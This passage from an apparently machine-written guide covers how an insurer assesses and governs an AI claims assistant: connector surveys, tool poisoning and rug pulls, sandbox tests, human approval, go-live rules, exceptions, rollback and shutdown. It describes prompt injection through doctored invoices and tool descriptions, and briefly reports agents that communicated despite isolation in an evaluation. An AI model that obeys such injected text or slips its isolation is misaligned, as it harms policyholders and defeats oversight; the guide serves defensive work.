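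| Limits on actions | Cap the time, tokens and money that one task can use | A task built to loop forever stops at the cap |
| Human approval | Block high-impact actions until a person approves them | The payment system rejects an unapproved payment |
| Approved servers | Connect only to MCP servers on a list | The assistant refuses an unlisted test server |
| Checks on each request | Check the access token and the right to use the particular tool every time | The connector refuses an expired token, and a valid one used for the wrong tool |
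| Tool output | Check it and screen it for hidden instructions before the model reads it | The screen catches instructions planted in test claims |

At Level 2, the draft also requires software, not the model, to make every access decision. If a model reads "this handler may see all claims" in an invoice and repeats it, the statement should have no effect. Level 2 also requires both the agent and the person it works for to have permission. If a handler may see all motor claims but the assistant may see only the open one, the narrower limit applies.

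The requirement on tool output is the least reliable of the six. A format check can confirm that a claim description is text of at most 2,000 characters, but a hidden instruction can meet the same limits. Screening catches only some of these instructions. Teams also tend to trust data from their own database, although customers wrote part of it. The insurer should use screening to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but base its worst case on what the agent's permissions allow.

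### The Agent Control Standard

AISVS describes what an assessor should verify but doesn't provide a common way to enforce rules on agents from different suppliers. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to provide one. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received ACS as a donation. Microsoft also uses the abbreviation ACS for its separate Agent Control Specification project, so a contract should use the full name.

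ACS defines hooks, points where an agent pauses so that a separate program can check its next action. *Agent Control Standard*, a proposed text of version 0.1.0 from May 2026, calls that program a "Guardian Agent" and lists five verdicts it can give: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. The launch announcement, 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, mentions only the first three. In the claims assistant, the agent would pause at a hook before the connector wrote a note, and the Guardian Agent would deny the write if the note belonged to a different claim.

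The proposed text also covers logs and an agent bill of materials, a list of the agent's models, tools and MCP servers that updates when one of them changes. These are optional profiles, and only the core is mandatory. Even in the core, the hook for retrieving documents is only a recommendation, so an assistant could conform to ACS without any check when it retrieves a doctored invoice. An assessor should therefore ask which hooks a product supports.

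The project's page, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, describes version 0.1 as a public preview of documentation and definitions. Version 1 is meant to add working hooks for agents and a sample guardian. Version 2 is meant to produce the bill of materials in existing formats such as CycloneDX. Version 3 is meant to extend MCP to support denying and modifying actions, and to include an agent that can do both. This roadmap may be somewhat out of date, since the proposed text already includes a working draft for CycloneDX.

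The insurer shouldn't make ACS a requirement yet. The database can enforce the rule about the open claim today, and it will still do so if a guardian fails. If the insurer later adds a guardian, the assessor should switch it off during a test and confirm that the assistant stops. The guardian also has to cover every path to the same action. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, notes that a policy check is weak if an agent can reach the same effect by a second path.

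### Flaws in real connectors

Many connectors come from small outside developers, and researchers have surveyed them several times. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, Hasan and colleagues found general security flaws in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when it decides which tool to call.

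In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. The scanner flagged serious flaws in 11.1% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, and only 56% were real. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of servers with serious flaws to about 7.6%. Most of these servers accept requests over a network without checking who sent them, which matters less for a connector that the insurer runs behind its own access controls. The scanner was least reliable when it reported command injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command on the server. Only 17% of those alarms were real.

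Both surveys examined code, but Padilla (2026) attacked running servers for *Exposed by Design*. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to run database commands. These affected at most 16% of the tested servers, and fewer if some had several. Padilla also reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access. That figure may overstate the problem, because servers that require a login are harder for an outsider to test, and some servers offer only public information.

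| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Code analysis | 7.2% with general flaws, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao, as cited by Kraishan | 67,057 entries in six registries | Analysis of names and descriptions | 833 vulnerable servers (1.2% of entries) |
| Padilla | 414 running servers | Live attacks | 68 vulnerabilities |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | Code scan, corrected by hand checks | About 7.6% with serious flaws |

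The rates differ mainly because the researchers looked for different things, so they don't show whether connectors are getting safer. Still, given these rates, an assessor can't assume a connector is sound. Popularity is little help in judging one, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and its number of flaws.

The security firm Koi Security discovered a backdoor in postmark-mcp, a connector for sending email. According to *Response to NIST Request for Information*, one line of malicious code secretly copied thousands of emails a day, and the backdoor affected about 300 organisations, though that number is probably an estimate. A permission review alone would not have caught the extra copies, because an email connector needs permission to send email. The assessor also has to read the code or watch where the data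 goes.

### Connectors that change after approval

A connector can pass its assessment and turn malicious later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026) describes several forms. The supplier may replace a tool's description with a poisoned one, move the service to an attacker's server, or add a backdoor to the code while leaving the description unchanged. The change can also come from a hijacked software library the connector uses. *MCP-38* adds that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

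Changes are common. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools it tracked and withdrawn 22.1%. Most of these changes are presumably honest improvements. More worrying, 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) had moved their service to a different host under the same registry name. The reason can be innocent, such as a new hosting company, but the insurer would still be sending claims data to a machine that nobody had assessed.

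The public registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show every change, and the insurer needs its own record. The insurer can keep a hash of every tool description and block a connector when any of its descriptions changes, until someone has reviewed the new text. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the connectors that have changed before misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also checking all connectors at intervals.

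A hash of the description won't detect a change to the code alone. When a supplier runs a connector remotely, the insurer can't see the code, so it faces the same problem as with the hosted model. For Tier 3, the insurer should run the connector on its own servers, with fixed versions of the connector and every library. But security fixes then no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to review and install them.

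### Testing isolation

Isolation is meant to limit the damage if a connector is malicious. Under the draft AISVS chapter, organisations run each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access only to the files and network addresses the tool needs. However, isolation may not work as intended. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

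The assessor therefore tries to reach an outside web address, the payroll database and the model's files from inside the connector's sandbox. Because sessions can share temporary files or stored search results, the assessor also plants a made-up word in one test handler's session and looks for it in another's while both are logged in. All these attempts should fail. As with the attack tests, the assessor first runs them on a weakened copy, in this case one with the restrictions switched off, where they should succeed.

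Permitted actions can still be misused, even in a perfect sandbox. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* gives the example of an isolated agent that is allowed to send email and sends the wrong one. In the claims assistant, the most costly permitted action is proposing a payment, which a handler has to approve.

### Human approval and its limits

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) identifies three ways developers build human control into MCP applications: the application waits for approval, logs actions for later review, or runs only what is on an allowed list. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that applications ask the user to confirm every tool call by default, but also offer an option to run some or all tools automatically.

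Users understandably accept that offer. If the assistant makes 12 tool calls per claim and a handler processes 50 claims a day, confirming every call means 600 prompts a day. At five seconds each, that takes 50 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If the handler had to approve only the payments, one per claim, there would be 50 prompts.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't entirely solve the problem, because successful attacks are so rare. Under the insurer's assumptions, about one claim in 50,000 would contain a payment that an attacker had increased. A handler who processes 11,000 claims a year would see one about every four and a half years. Handlers also look for the assistant's own mistakes, which are much more frequent and give them a reason to stay alert. But an attacker can choose an amount that looks more plausible than many of those mistakes.

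Approval also comes too late to prevent a leak. By the time the handler sees the proposed payment, the model has already read the records, and the screen may have loaded the image. The insurer should therefore count approval as a safeguard only for payments and other actions that happen afterwards, and not in its worst case for data.

Each approval has to cover a specific action. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* warns that general permission to use tools can turn consent to a search into consent to a transfer. At Level 2, the draft AISVS chapter requires an approval screen that shows the complete details, and approvals that apply only to those details, work once and expire. The insurer should go further and have ordinary software take the amount, the invoice total and the bank account directly from the database. If the handler relies on the model's summary, a manipulated model can propose a false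 payment and also write the explanation that makes it look right.

The insurer can test whether handlers really check payments by placing 50 wrong ones among their ordinary work and counting how many they stop. Handlers should know that such tests take place, but not when. If they stop 40, the insurer should expect them to miss at least a fifth of real attacks. It could then require a second person to check large payments, or reduce each handler's workload.

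The insurer adds these items to the agent module. It chose the numbers itself, and all the items apply to Tier 3.

| Item | Requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| CON-04 | The connector has only the tools and rights the task needs | The live tool list and the database account's rights match the approved list |
| CON-05 | A changed tool description stops the connector | The assistant refuses a test copy with one changed word |
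| CON-06 | Each task stops after 40 tool calls | A task built to loop makes no 41st call |
| CON-07 | The connector's sandbox works | Every breakout attempt succeeds on the unrestricted copy and fails on the real one |
| CON-08 | Handlers check the payments they approve | They stop at least 45 of 50 planted wrong payments |
| AST-01 | No route carries another customer's data from a store to an exit | The assessor has listed every route and shown by test where each one breaks |

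The connector fails CON-04 on its first assessment because the tool for deleting notes is still live. The claims IT team removed the tool from the model's instructions but left it on the server, so an injected instruction could still make the model call it by name. The team has to remove the tool from the server and revoke the account's permission to delete notes before the assessor repeats the check.

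## Deciding whether a component may go live

Once the assessor has completed a component's form, someone has to use it to decide whether to allow, hold or block the component. The insurer should set the rule for this decision before any results come in, because a team that has spent months building an assistant will tend to favour whichever rule lets it launch.

### Three decision rules

The strictest rule is that a component must meet every requirement. This works for a short list, but almost nothing passes a long one. If a good component has a 98% chance of meeting each of 100 independent requirements, it has only a 13% chance of meeting them all. Staff may respond by softening the wording of awkward requirements or marking them "not applicable". The rule can also fail to separate good components from bad ones, as happened when Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory. They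 suggest trying a rule on a few typical projects first. If more than about 90% of attack techniques get the worst result in most of those projects, the rule is too strict.

A weighted score assigns points to each checklist item and passes the component if its total reaches a pass mark. This tolerates small failures, but it can also pass a component that has a fatal gap. For example, if the claims assistant is scored on 100 equally weighted items with a pass mark of 80%, it could fail 20 of them, including a critical one, and still pass.

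| Version | Unmet items | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CON-01, so the connector can read every claim | 99% | One doctored invoice can expose 500,000 claims |
| B | Six record-keeping items | 94% | Auditors have to chase missing records |

Both versions pass, and the dangerous one scores higher. Giving CON-01 more weight helps, but the same fix can't work for every item that needs it. With a pass mark of 80%, failing one item stops a component only if that item carries more than a fifth of the points. At most four items can carry that much, and the claims assistant has more than four whose failure could be disastrous.

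The third rule makes some items mandatory and leaves the rest to a named person's judgement. CMMC, a US programme that checks defence contractors' cybersecurity, combines it with the other two. *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires Level 1 contractors to meet every requirement. At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points, one per requirement, and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the gap could cause. A contractor with one 5-point gap would still score 95%.

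CMMC therefore doesn't rely on the score alone. Under the eCFR rules, a contractor can get a temporary Level 2 pass with a score of at least 80%, but only if each unmet requirement is worth one point (with one exception for encryption) and none is among six that can't be deferred. With those conditions in place, the minimum score only limits a contractor to 22 minor gaps.

The insurer should use the third rule, which makes an item mandatory if the law requires it, if its failure alone could cause irreversible harm, or if other limits depend on it. For the claims assistant, the mandatory items are MOD-01, MOD-02, CON-01, CON-03, OUT-01, HOS-05 and the leak limit in INJ-01. CON-03 is mandatory because the insurer accepted a 1% success rate for inflated payments on the assumption that a handler approves each payment.

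| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Allow | The component meets every mandatory item, and each other unmet item has an exception |
| Hold | A mandatory item is unmet or unchecked, or another such item has no exception |
| Block | The assessor finds evidence of tampering, or the planned use cannot meet a legal duty |

The insurer also borrows CMMC's idea of a cap and allows at most five open exceptions for a Tier 3 system. Several small gaps can together give an attacker a way in, even when each looks harmless.

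### The Southampton framework

The third rule's weak point is its reliance on judgement, because two people can weigh the same gaps differently. The framework from Huang and colleagues at the University of Southampton turns much of that judgement into rules that a program can apply.

It defines 62 controls. For each control, an assessor inspects specified evidence and gives a score from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). For limits on how often someone can query a model, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer organisation, and 3 a limit that adapts to use.

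The program then works out how well these controls hinder each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS lists mitigations for each technique, and the framework links each mitigation to mandatory and compensating controls. A mitigation's strength is

min(weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control).

An empty group counts as 3. A mitigation is core if it blocks something the attack depends on, and optional if it only adds further protection. The program uses the first row below that applies.

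| Feasibility of the attack | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (most feasible) | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
| 0 (least feasible) | Every core mitigation has strength 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

Feasibility is a ranking and doesn't give the probability of an attack. The system's owner separately rates the impact of a successful attack, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe).

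Suppose the insurer applies this method to the theft of claim data through the handler's screen and defines one core mitigation and no optional ones. The two mandatory controls are the database's limit on the connector, which scores 3, and the block on outside images, which scores 1 because it is active in only some browsers. The compensating controls are a filter on uploads, which scores 2, and alerts about unusual database use, which score 0 because nobody has set them up.

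The weakest mandatory score is 1 and the strongest compensating score is 2, so the mitigation has strength 1 and the attack has feasibility 2. If the IT team enforces the image block in every browser, that control's score rises to 3. The upload filter then sets the limit, so the strength rises to 2 and the feasibility falls to 1. The table shows two more cases.

| Mandatory scores | Compensating scores | Average of all four | Strength | Feasibility |
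|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 2 and 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

The third row has the highest average but the worst possible feasibility. It also shows why the name "compensating" is misleading. Security staff normally use the word for a control that makes up for a missing one, but in this formula compensating controls can stand in only for each other, and even two perfect ones can't make up for a missing mandatory control.

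The last row looks too harsh, because a database that refuses every request for another claim is good protection even without an upload filter. The insurer could avoid this result by leaving the compensating group empty for that mitigation, but it would have to record that choice in a signed, versioned policy. The policy also specifies the edition of ATLAS, the scoring guide, the mandatory controls, the core mitigations and the impact levels, and a change log gives the reason for each change. Every assessment report identifies the policy and records its hash, so another assessor can apply the same rules to the same scores. A project manager who wants to downgrade a mandatory control has to change the policy, where others can see it.

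### How the researchers tested it

Huang and colleagues first tested the program's logic with a solver, software that searches all permitted scores for a counterexample. The solver checked 302 properties of the rules and found no counterexamples.

| Property | Checks |
|---|---|
| Every strength and feasibility stays between 0 and 3 | 86 |
| Every set of scores produces a result | 54 |
| Each result follows the order of the rules | 108 |
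| Raising a control's score never makes an attack more feasible | 54 |

The last property matters at a gate because a team should never get a worse result for fixing something. But these proofs only show that the program applies its rules consistently, not that the rules describe real attackers.

The researchers then scored their five open-source projects on only the 15 of the 62 controls for which a public code repository might contain evidence. For each project, they multiplied feasibility by impact for every technique and added up the results to get a summary index with a maximum of 324. They then recalculated the index as if a set of common controls, such as vulnerability scanning and fixed software versions, had top scores.

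| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before | Techniques at feasibility 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The worst-case risk, meaning the highest value for any one technique, stayed the same in all five projects. A total is a poor basis for a decision because it can fall while the easiest attacks remain as easy as before. KServe's index fell by 7%, but the whole improvement came from seven techniques that moved from 1 to 0, while 19 techniques remained at the highest feasibility.

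In a more realistic test, the researchers added an automatic software inventory and a code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, then scored them again. In each project, one of 54 techniques became less feasible. The framework therefore responds to real engineering work, though these two general improvements changed very little.

People still assign the scores, and they often disagree. Every technique was also given an impact score of 2, so the results can't be used to judge how well the framework ranks attacks of different severity. Most importantly, nobody attacked the projects, so it is unknown whether a technique rated 1 succeeds less often than one rated 3.

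The insurer would do well to copy the weakest-link logic and the signed policy. It shouldn't base a launch decision on the summary index, particularly when it has measured attack success rates itself.

### Exceptions

An exception lets a component go live for a limited time with a requirement unmet. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, the April 2026 draft of an AISVS chapter, requires at Level 3 that a failed validation automatically block deployment unless people named in advance approve an override and document the business reasons. The insurer, which applies Level 3 only in selected chapters, should add this requirement because without it, anyone who can deploy software can in effect grant an exception.

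The insurer gives this authority to more senior people as the risk rises, and for shorter periods.

| Tier | Who may grant an exception | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of the department that uses the component | 90 days |
| 2 | Head of information security | 60 days |
| 3 | Chief risk officer | 30 days |

The person who requests an exception, the person who assessed the component and the person who approves the request must be three different people. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a useful test of independence. A reviewer who can modify the component, the policy or the pass criteria isn't independent enough for a critical decision. A second AI review doesn't become independent just because it uses a different model or prompt.

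Koch would record an unmet requirement with an exception as "waived", never as "pass". CMMC is more lenient and counts a lasting exception as met if the contractor describes it in its security plan. CMMC's approach makes the form look tidier, but a later reader who sees only the results will miss the gap. Nobody has yet shown that Koch's scheme works better in production, but using a separate word would take the insurer almost no extra work. Koch also rules out exceptions for the integrity of the gate itself, so nobody may waive, for example, the check that the approved files are the ones going live.

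An exception's expiry date needs a consequence. A contractor's temporary CMMC pass, for example, lapses unless a new assessment confirms within 180 days that the gaps are closed. The insurer can program its gateway to stop sending claims to a component on the day its exception expires, which is much harder to ignore than a reminder email. The approver's superior may renew an exception once, after which the team must meet the requirement or withdraw the component.

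The insurer also needs an offsetting measure that hinders the same attack as the missing control. Suppose handlers stop only 43 of the 50 wrong payments planted for CON-08, two short of the minimum. The offsetting measure could be a second person who checks every payment above €1,000 until the handlers pass a new test. By the insurer's earlier guesses, it would face about 16 attacks in 30 days, and a 1% success rate would give an average of 0.16 inflated payments. At €3,000 each, the expected loss is about €500 even if nobody notices any of them, which the chief risk officer can reasonably accept.

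For CON-01, however, the same calculation with an unrestricted connector and a 0.1% success rate for leaks gives an average of about 8,200 claims exposed over 30 days. A second signature on a payment wouldn't prevent any of these leaks. This is why a mandatory item can't have an exception.

Emergencies need a faster route. If fraudsters start sharing a wording that works, the claims IT team may have to change the prompt template that evening. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines allow retroactive approval, but auditors look for written emergency criteria and a review afterwards. The insurer lets the on-call security manager approve a change that adds a restriction, and requires a full assessment within two working days. A change that removes a restriction has to wait for the full assessment. Auditors also check that the company tracks all exceptions and their expiry dates in one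 place and looks for patterns in them. If four teams ask for the same exception, the problem is probably in a shared platform or in the requirement.

### Staged rollout

After approval at the gate, the assistant may reach handlers on different days. The draft chapter on model changes has five requirements for releasing, reversing and stopping a model. The last column gives the insurer's own tests.

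| Draft number | Level | Requirement | Test on the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3.1 | 2 | Release gradually, and roll back automatically when errors, delays, guardrail alerts or tool failures pass agreed limits | A simulated burst of errors triggers a rollback |
| 3.3.5 | 2 | Keep the caches, sessions and search indexes of parallel versions separate | A made-up word planted through one version never appears in the other |
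| 3.3.2 | 2 | Restore the complete model state in one step | After a rollback, every hash matches the earlier release |
| 3.3.3 | 3 | Disable the model within a set time | A drill takes less than five minutes |
| 3.3.4 | 3 | Cut off tools, retrieval, credentials and memory as well | The connector's credential fails after the drill |

The insurer begins with a shadow stage, in which the assistant processes real claims but can't write to the database, and handlers don't see its drafts. After two weeks, 5% of handlers start using it. This rises to 25% two weeks later and to all handlers two weeks after that.

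A staged rollout is good at revealing ordinary faults but provides very little evidence about attacks. With 100,000 claims a year, 5% of handlers would process about 190 in two weeks. If the assistant wrongly refused 5% of those claims, the team would see about ten refusals. But if one claim in 500 contains a hidden instruction, the team should expect an average of only 0.4 attacks in that time. Two weeks without a detected attack are therefore no reason to relax a control. The early stages improve security mainly by limiting how many claims an attack can reach.

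CON-01 makes the database refuse any request for a claim other than the open one. An assistant that is working properly should almost never make such a request, so a refusal is a useful signal even when an attack fails. After a single refusal, the insurer pauses the rollout until someone finds the cause.

Separate caches matter because cached data can remain after the version that saved it is rolled back. If the new assistant saves search results that include a hidden instruction, and the old one reads the same cache, the problem spreads from the trial group to everybody else.

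### Rolling back the whole state

A rollback returns the assistant to an earlier state that worked. Under the draft requirement, the team must restore the weights, settings, adapters and safety models together. If the team restored only the main model, the old model would run with the new adapter, a combination nobody had tested.

The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that prompt templates, content filters and vector databases can be rolled back too. The vector database is the most awkward for the insurer, because restoring last week's copy removes a poisoned document but also every genuine invoice that customers have uploaded since. The data team therefore has to restore the old copy, screen the newer uploads and add them back. Auditors also ask who may order a rollback, how long it should take and whether the company has practised it.

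Some effects remain after a perfect rollback. A leak can't be reversed, and restoring the old version of the assistant won't remove false notes that the new one wrote in the claims database. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the draft AISVS chapter on agents, covers compensating actions at Level 3, where organisations define and test steps that reverse what an agent did. If each note carries the version number of the assistant that wrote it, staff can find and review all the suspect notes.

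An earlier version may also be unsafe. If the insurer updated the connector to close a security hole, rolling back reopens it. The team should remove unsafe versions from the list of approved releases so that the server won't load them. If no safe version is left, the insurer has to shut the assistant down.

### Emergency shutdown

Turning off the main model wouldn't stop the claims assistant. The overload software would treat the main model as having no spare capacity and send every request to the hosted fallback, where the same doctored invoices might work just as well. An attacker who had taken over the connector could also keep reading claims through the connector's database account.

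A proper shutdown starts with revoking the connector's database credential, because that cuts off the claims data even if other components are still running. The team then closes the gateway, which stops both models, and disables access to the retrieval store. The draft chapter on agents adds, also at Level 3, that a multi-agent system needs a way to halt all its agents and prevent new ones from starting.

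The on-call engineer should be able to shut down the assistant without asking anyone. At 400 claims per working day, a needless half-day shutdown would leave handlers to write about 200 summaries by hand. Waiting two hours for a manager during a real leak could do far more harm. Restarting the assistant requires approval from the person who approved the launch.

Handlers also have to be ready to work without the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for plans and exercises that prepare staff to keep working when an AI service is unavailable. If nobody has practised this, managers will be slower to order a shutdown when they need one.

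### The decision record

The insurer records each decision on one page. Koch lists what such a record should include, most importantly the exact version of the component and the policy that applied to it. Immediately before launch, the deployment software compares both with the live files and checks that the approval and any exceptions are still valid. If someone has changed the prompt template since the assessment, the approval no longer applies. At Level 2, the draft AISVS chapter on model changes also requires audit records that nobody can alter, so the insurer signs the page and stores it where staff can add records but not edit existing ones.

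The record below uses invented results to show how the decision might look after the claims IT team has fixed the faults found in the first assessment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and tier | Assembled claims assistant, release 1.0, Tier 3 |
| Approved use | Drafting claim summaries and proposing payments; no use in setting premiums |
| Exact version | Signed list of hashes for the model, adapter, prompt template, connector and gateway settings; dated version of the hosted fallback |
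| Rules | Checklist 1.0 and decision policy 1.0, with their hashes |
| Assessor | Security testing team, which can't change the assistant or the policy |
| Checklist results | 92 items met, 7 not applicable, 1 not met, 0 not checked; all mandatory items met |
| Fixed attack tests | Leaks: 0 of 2,995; false notes: 0 of 598; inflated payments: 2 of 628; standing instructions revealed: 0 of 59 |
| Adaptive test | Ten working days; no customer data left the system; the best wording raised 4% of payments |
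| Harmless claims refused | 11 of 500; the limit is 16 |
| Worst case with a hijacked model | A false note and an inflated proposal on the open claim; no access to other claims |
| Unmet item | CON-08: handlers stopped 43 of 50 planted payments; the limit is 45 |
| Exception | Waived until 13 January 2027; a second person checks payments above €1,000 |
| Remaining doubts | The tests could miss a backdoor in the main model; the fallback's provider keeps requests for 30 days; many attack cases resemble each other |
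| Rollout | Shadow stage from 14 December 2026, then 5%, 25% and all handlers, at two-week intervals |
| Rollback and shutdown | No earlier release exists, so handlers return to manual work; the shutdown drill took four minutes |
| Next assessment | After any change to a listed component, and by 1 June 2027 at the latest |
| Decision | Allow, with one exception; approved by the chief risk officer on 14 December 2026 |

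## Keeping the checklist current

The claims assistant's approval applies only to the exact set of components that the assessor tested against version 1.0 of the checklist. Both the components and the checklist will change. If the contractor delivers a new adapter, the checklist is still valid, but the old test results no longer describe the running system. The checklist may also have no item for a newly published attack, even if the assistant hasn't changed since launch.

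Changes to a component and changes to the checklist need separate procedures. A changed component goes back through some of the existing checks. When the checklist changes, the insurer has to work out which approved components the new items affect and how soon each must meet them.

### Changes that reopen an assessment

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification for AI agents, asked the FSB to define a "material change" and tie it to re-assessment. AIUC's definition covers any change that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier conclusion. This is hard to apply because a team has to guess the effect of a change before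 testing it. AIUC's list of examples is more practical, since anyone can tell whether an adapter is new. The table adapts the list to the claims assistant. Every change also reopens CORE-01, the inventory check.

| What changed | Items to check again | Attack tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, including a new quantised file | MOD-01 to MOD-05 | All fixed tests; the adaptive test for a new model |
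| Adapter | MOD-01 to MOD-05, and the search of its training claims for suspicious payments | All fixed tests on the self-hosted model |
| Prompt template or guardrail | PRM-01 | All fixed tests, on both models |
| Tool or connector | CON-01 to CON-07, AST-01 | Instructions hidden in the tool's output |
| Permission | CON-01, CON-04, AST-01, and the worst case | Attacks that use the new permission |
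| Provider's model version | HOS-02 to HOS-07 | All fixed tests on the fallback |
| Data source | DAT-01, AST-01 | Instructions hidden in the new kind of document |
| Use | Risk tier, legal duties and pass limits | Any test whose limit has changed |

AIUC also treats a change of scale as a reason to reassess. If the insurer doubled its claims volume, it should expect twice as many successful attacks a year with the same software, so it would need to review the limits.

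Some schemes set narrower triggers. HITRUST, which certifies security controls, requires organisations to document, test and approve every model change before deployment, and to read the release notes when they upgrade an outside model. That requirement covers only the model, so an insurer could meet it and still rewrite its prompt template every week without a test.

The insurer can't rely on teams to report every change. The deployment software already compares live files with the approved hashes, and the weekly check on the fallback looks for changes that the provider hasn't announced. File checks can't detect a change of use, so the component's owner has to confirm every quarter that it is still being used as approved.

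### Partial re-assessment and what it saves

Suppose the insurer has 40 approved components, each changes four times a year, and a full re-assessment takes three days. Fully re-assessing every change would take 480 person-days a year (40 × 4 × 3), which is more than two full-time assessors can do. If four in five changes need only half a day, the total falls to 160 person-days, with 64 for the 128 small re-assessments and 96 for the 32 full ones.

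Skipping checks after a change saves work only if those checks would have given the same result. AIUC prefers targeted re-assessment where the organisation can show which parts the change does not affect. For file checks, a matching hash is enough. It is harder to show that behaviour is unaffected, because a one-line edit to the prompt template changes only one hash but could affect every answer. The insurer should therefore carry over an attack result only if the model, adapter, prompt, guardrails, tools and data sources are all unchanged.

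A half-day re-assessment can still include thousands of automated attacks, with the assessor spending most of the time reading the cases whose results changed. The team that made the change has an incentive to choose the shorter re-assessment, so the deployment software should propose the checks from the table and an assessor should confirm them.

Each component also needs one full assessment a year, for reasons the next part explains. If the 32 full re-assessments fall on 32 different components, the insurer has to upgrade only eight small re-assessments to full ones, and the total rises to 180 days. If they all fall on the same eight components, it has to upgrade 32, and the total rises to 240 days. The three days allowed for a full assessment is an average over simple and complex components. The claims assistant's adaptive test takes two or three testers ten working days, so running it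 twice a year adds 40 to 60 person-days.

### Small changes that add up

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, gives a 10% rise or fall in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval. Including improvements is sensible because a sudden jump may mean the test cases have leaked or the test harness has broken.

Losses just under the threshold can still accumulate. If a model changes four times a year and each change lowers performance by 9% from the previous version, after two years it performs at 47% of its original level (0.91^8), though no change has needed approval. Comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment would put the second change over the threshold, since performance would by then be about 83% of the assessed level (0.91²).

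A percentage threshold also works poorly for attack success rates. If the rate for leaks is 0.1%, a relative rise of 10% is only 0.01 percentage points, which no practical test could detect. If the threshold instead means 10 percentage points, the leak rate could reach 10.1%, which would be disastrous. The insurer should keep its absolute limits for attacks and use the percentage threshold for ordinary work, such as how often the assistant reads an invoice correctly.

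Permissions can also accumulate without affecting any test score. Adding a website lookup in spring would increase the routes by which data could leave from six to 12, and adding a store of garages' bank details in summer would increase them to 18 (three sources × three stores × two exits). The assessor therefore needs the list of all changes since the last full assessment.

The assembled assistant changes most often because each of its seven components changes about four times a year. The insurer therefore reassesses it in full every six months, which fits the 1 June 2027 date in the decision record.

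### Version numbers for the checklist

AISVS is a good model for managing the checklist. OWASP's *AISVS Release Policy* explains that the project has to update more often than most security standards, while auditors and toolmakers need stable identifiers. The project uses two-part version numbers and limits what each kind of release may change.

| Kind of change | What OWASP may change | Version number |
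|---|---|---|
| Patch | Typos, links, and wording that doesn't affect the evidence | No new number |
| Minor release | Requirements and their levels, within the existing sections | v1.0 to v1.01 |
| Major release | Also chapters, sections, control objectives and numbering | v1.x to v2.0 |

A wording change counts as a patch only if an auditor would still request and accept the same evidence. In the insurer's checklist, rewriting "at least every 30 days" in CON-02 as "every 30 days or sooner" is a patch, but changing 30 to 60 needs a new version.

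OWASP locks each version on release and puts later work in a new folder, where version 1.01 is already in progress. A reader who finds v1.0-C9.4.3 in an old decision record can therefore look up the exact wording that applied. An identifier without a version points to the latest text, which may differ under the same number. For example, if version 1.01 added a maximum interval for changing credentials, a connector that passed under 1.0 could fail the requirement with the same number.

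OWASP also promises to keep updating the old version for a while after it starts a new major version, so that people have time to adjust to the restructuring. It will announce the length of that period when it starts the new version. After that, the old version is locked, but people can still cite it.

The insurer numbers its checklist the same way. Each release has a change log that gives the reason for every edit, the threat behind it and the modules it affects. Decision records already include the checklist's version and hash, much as the Southampton framework does with its scoring policy.

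### How often the sources change

The sources behind the checklist change at very different rates.

| Source | Releases in 2025 and 2026 | Stated schedule |
|---|---|---|
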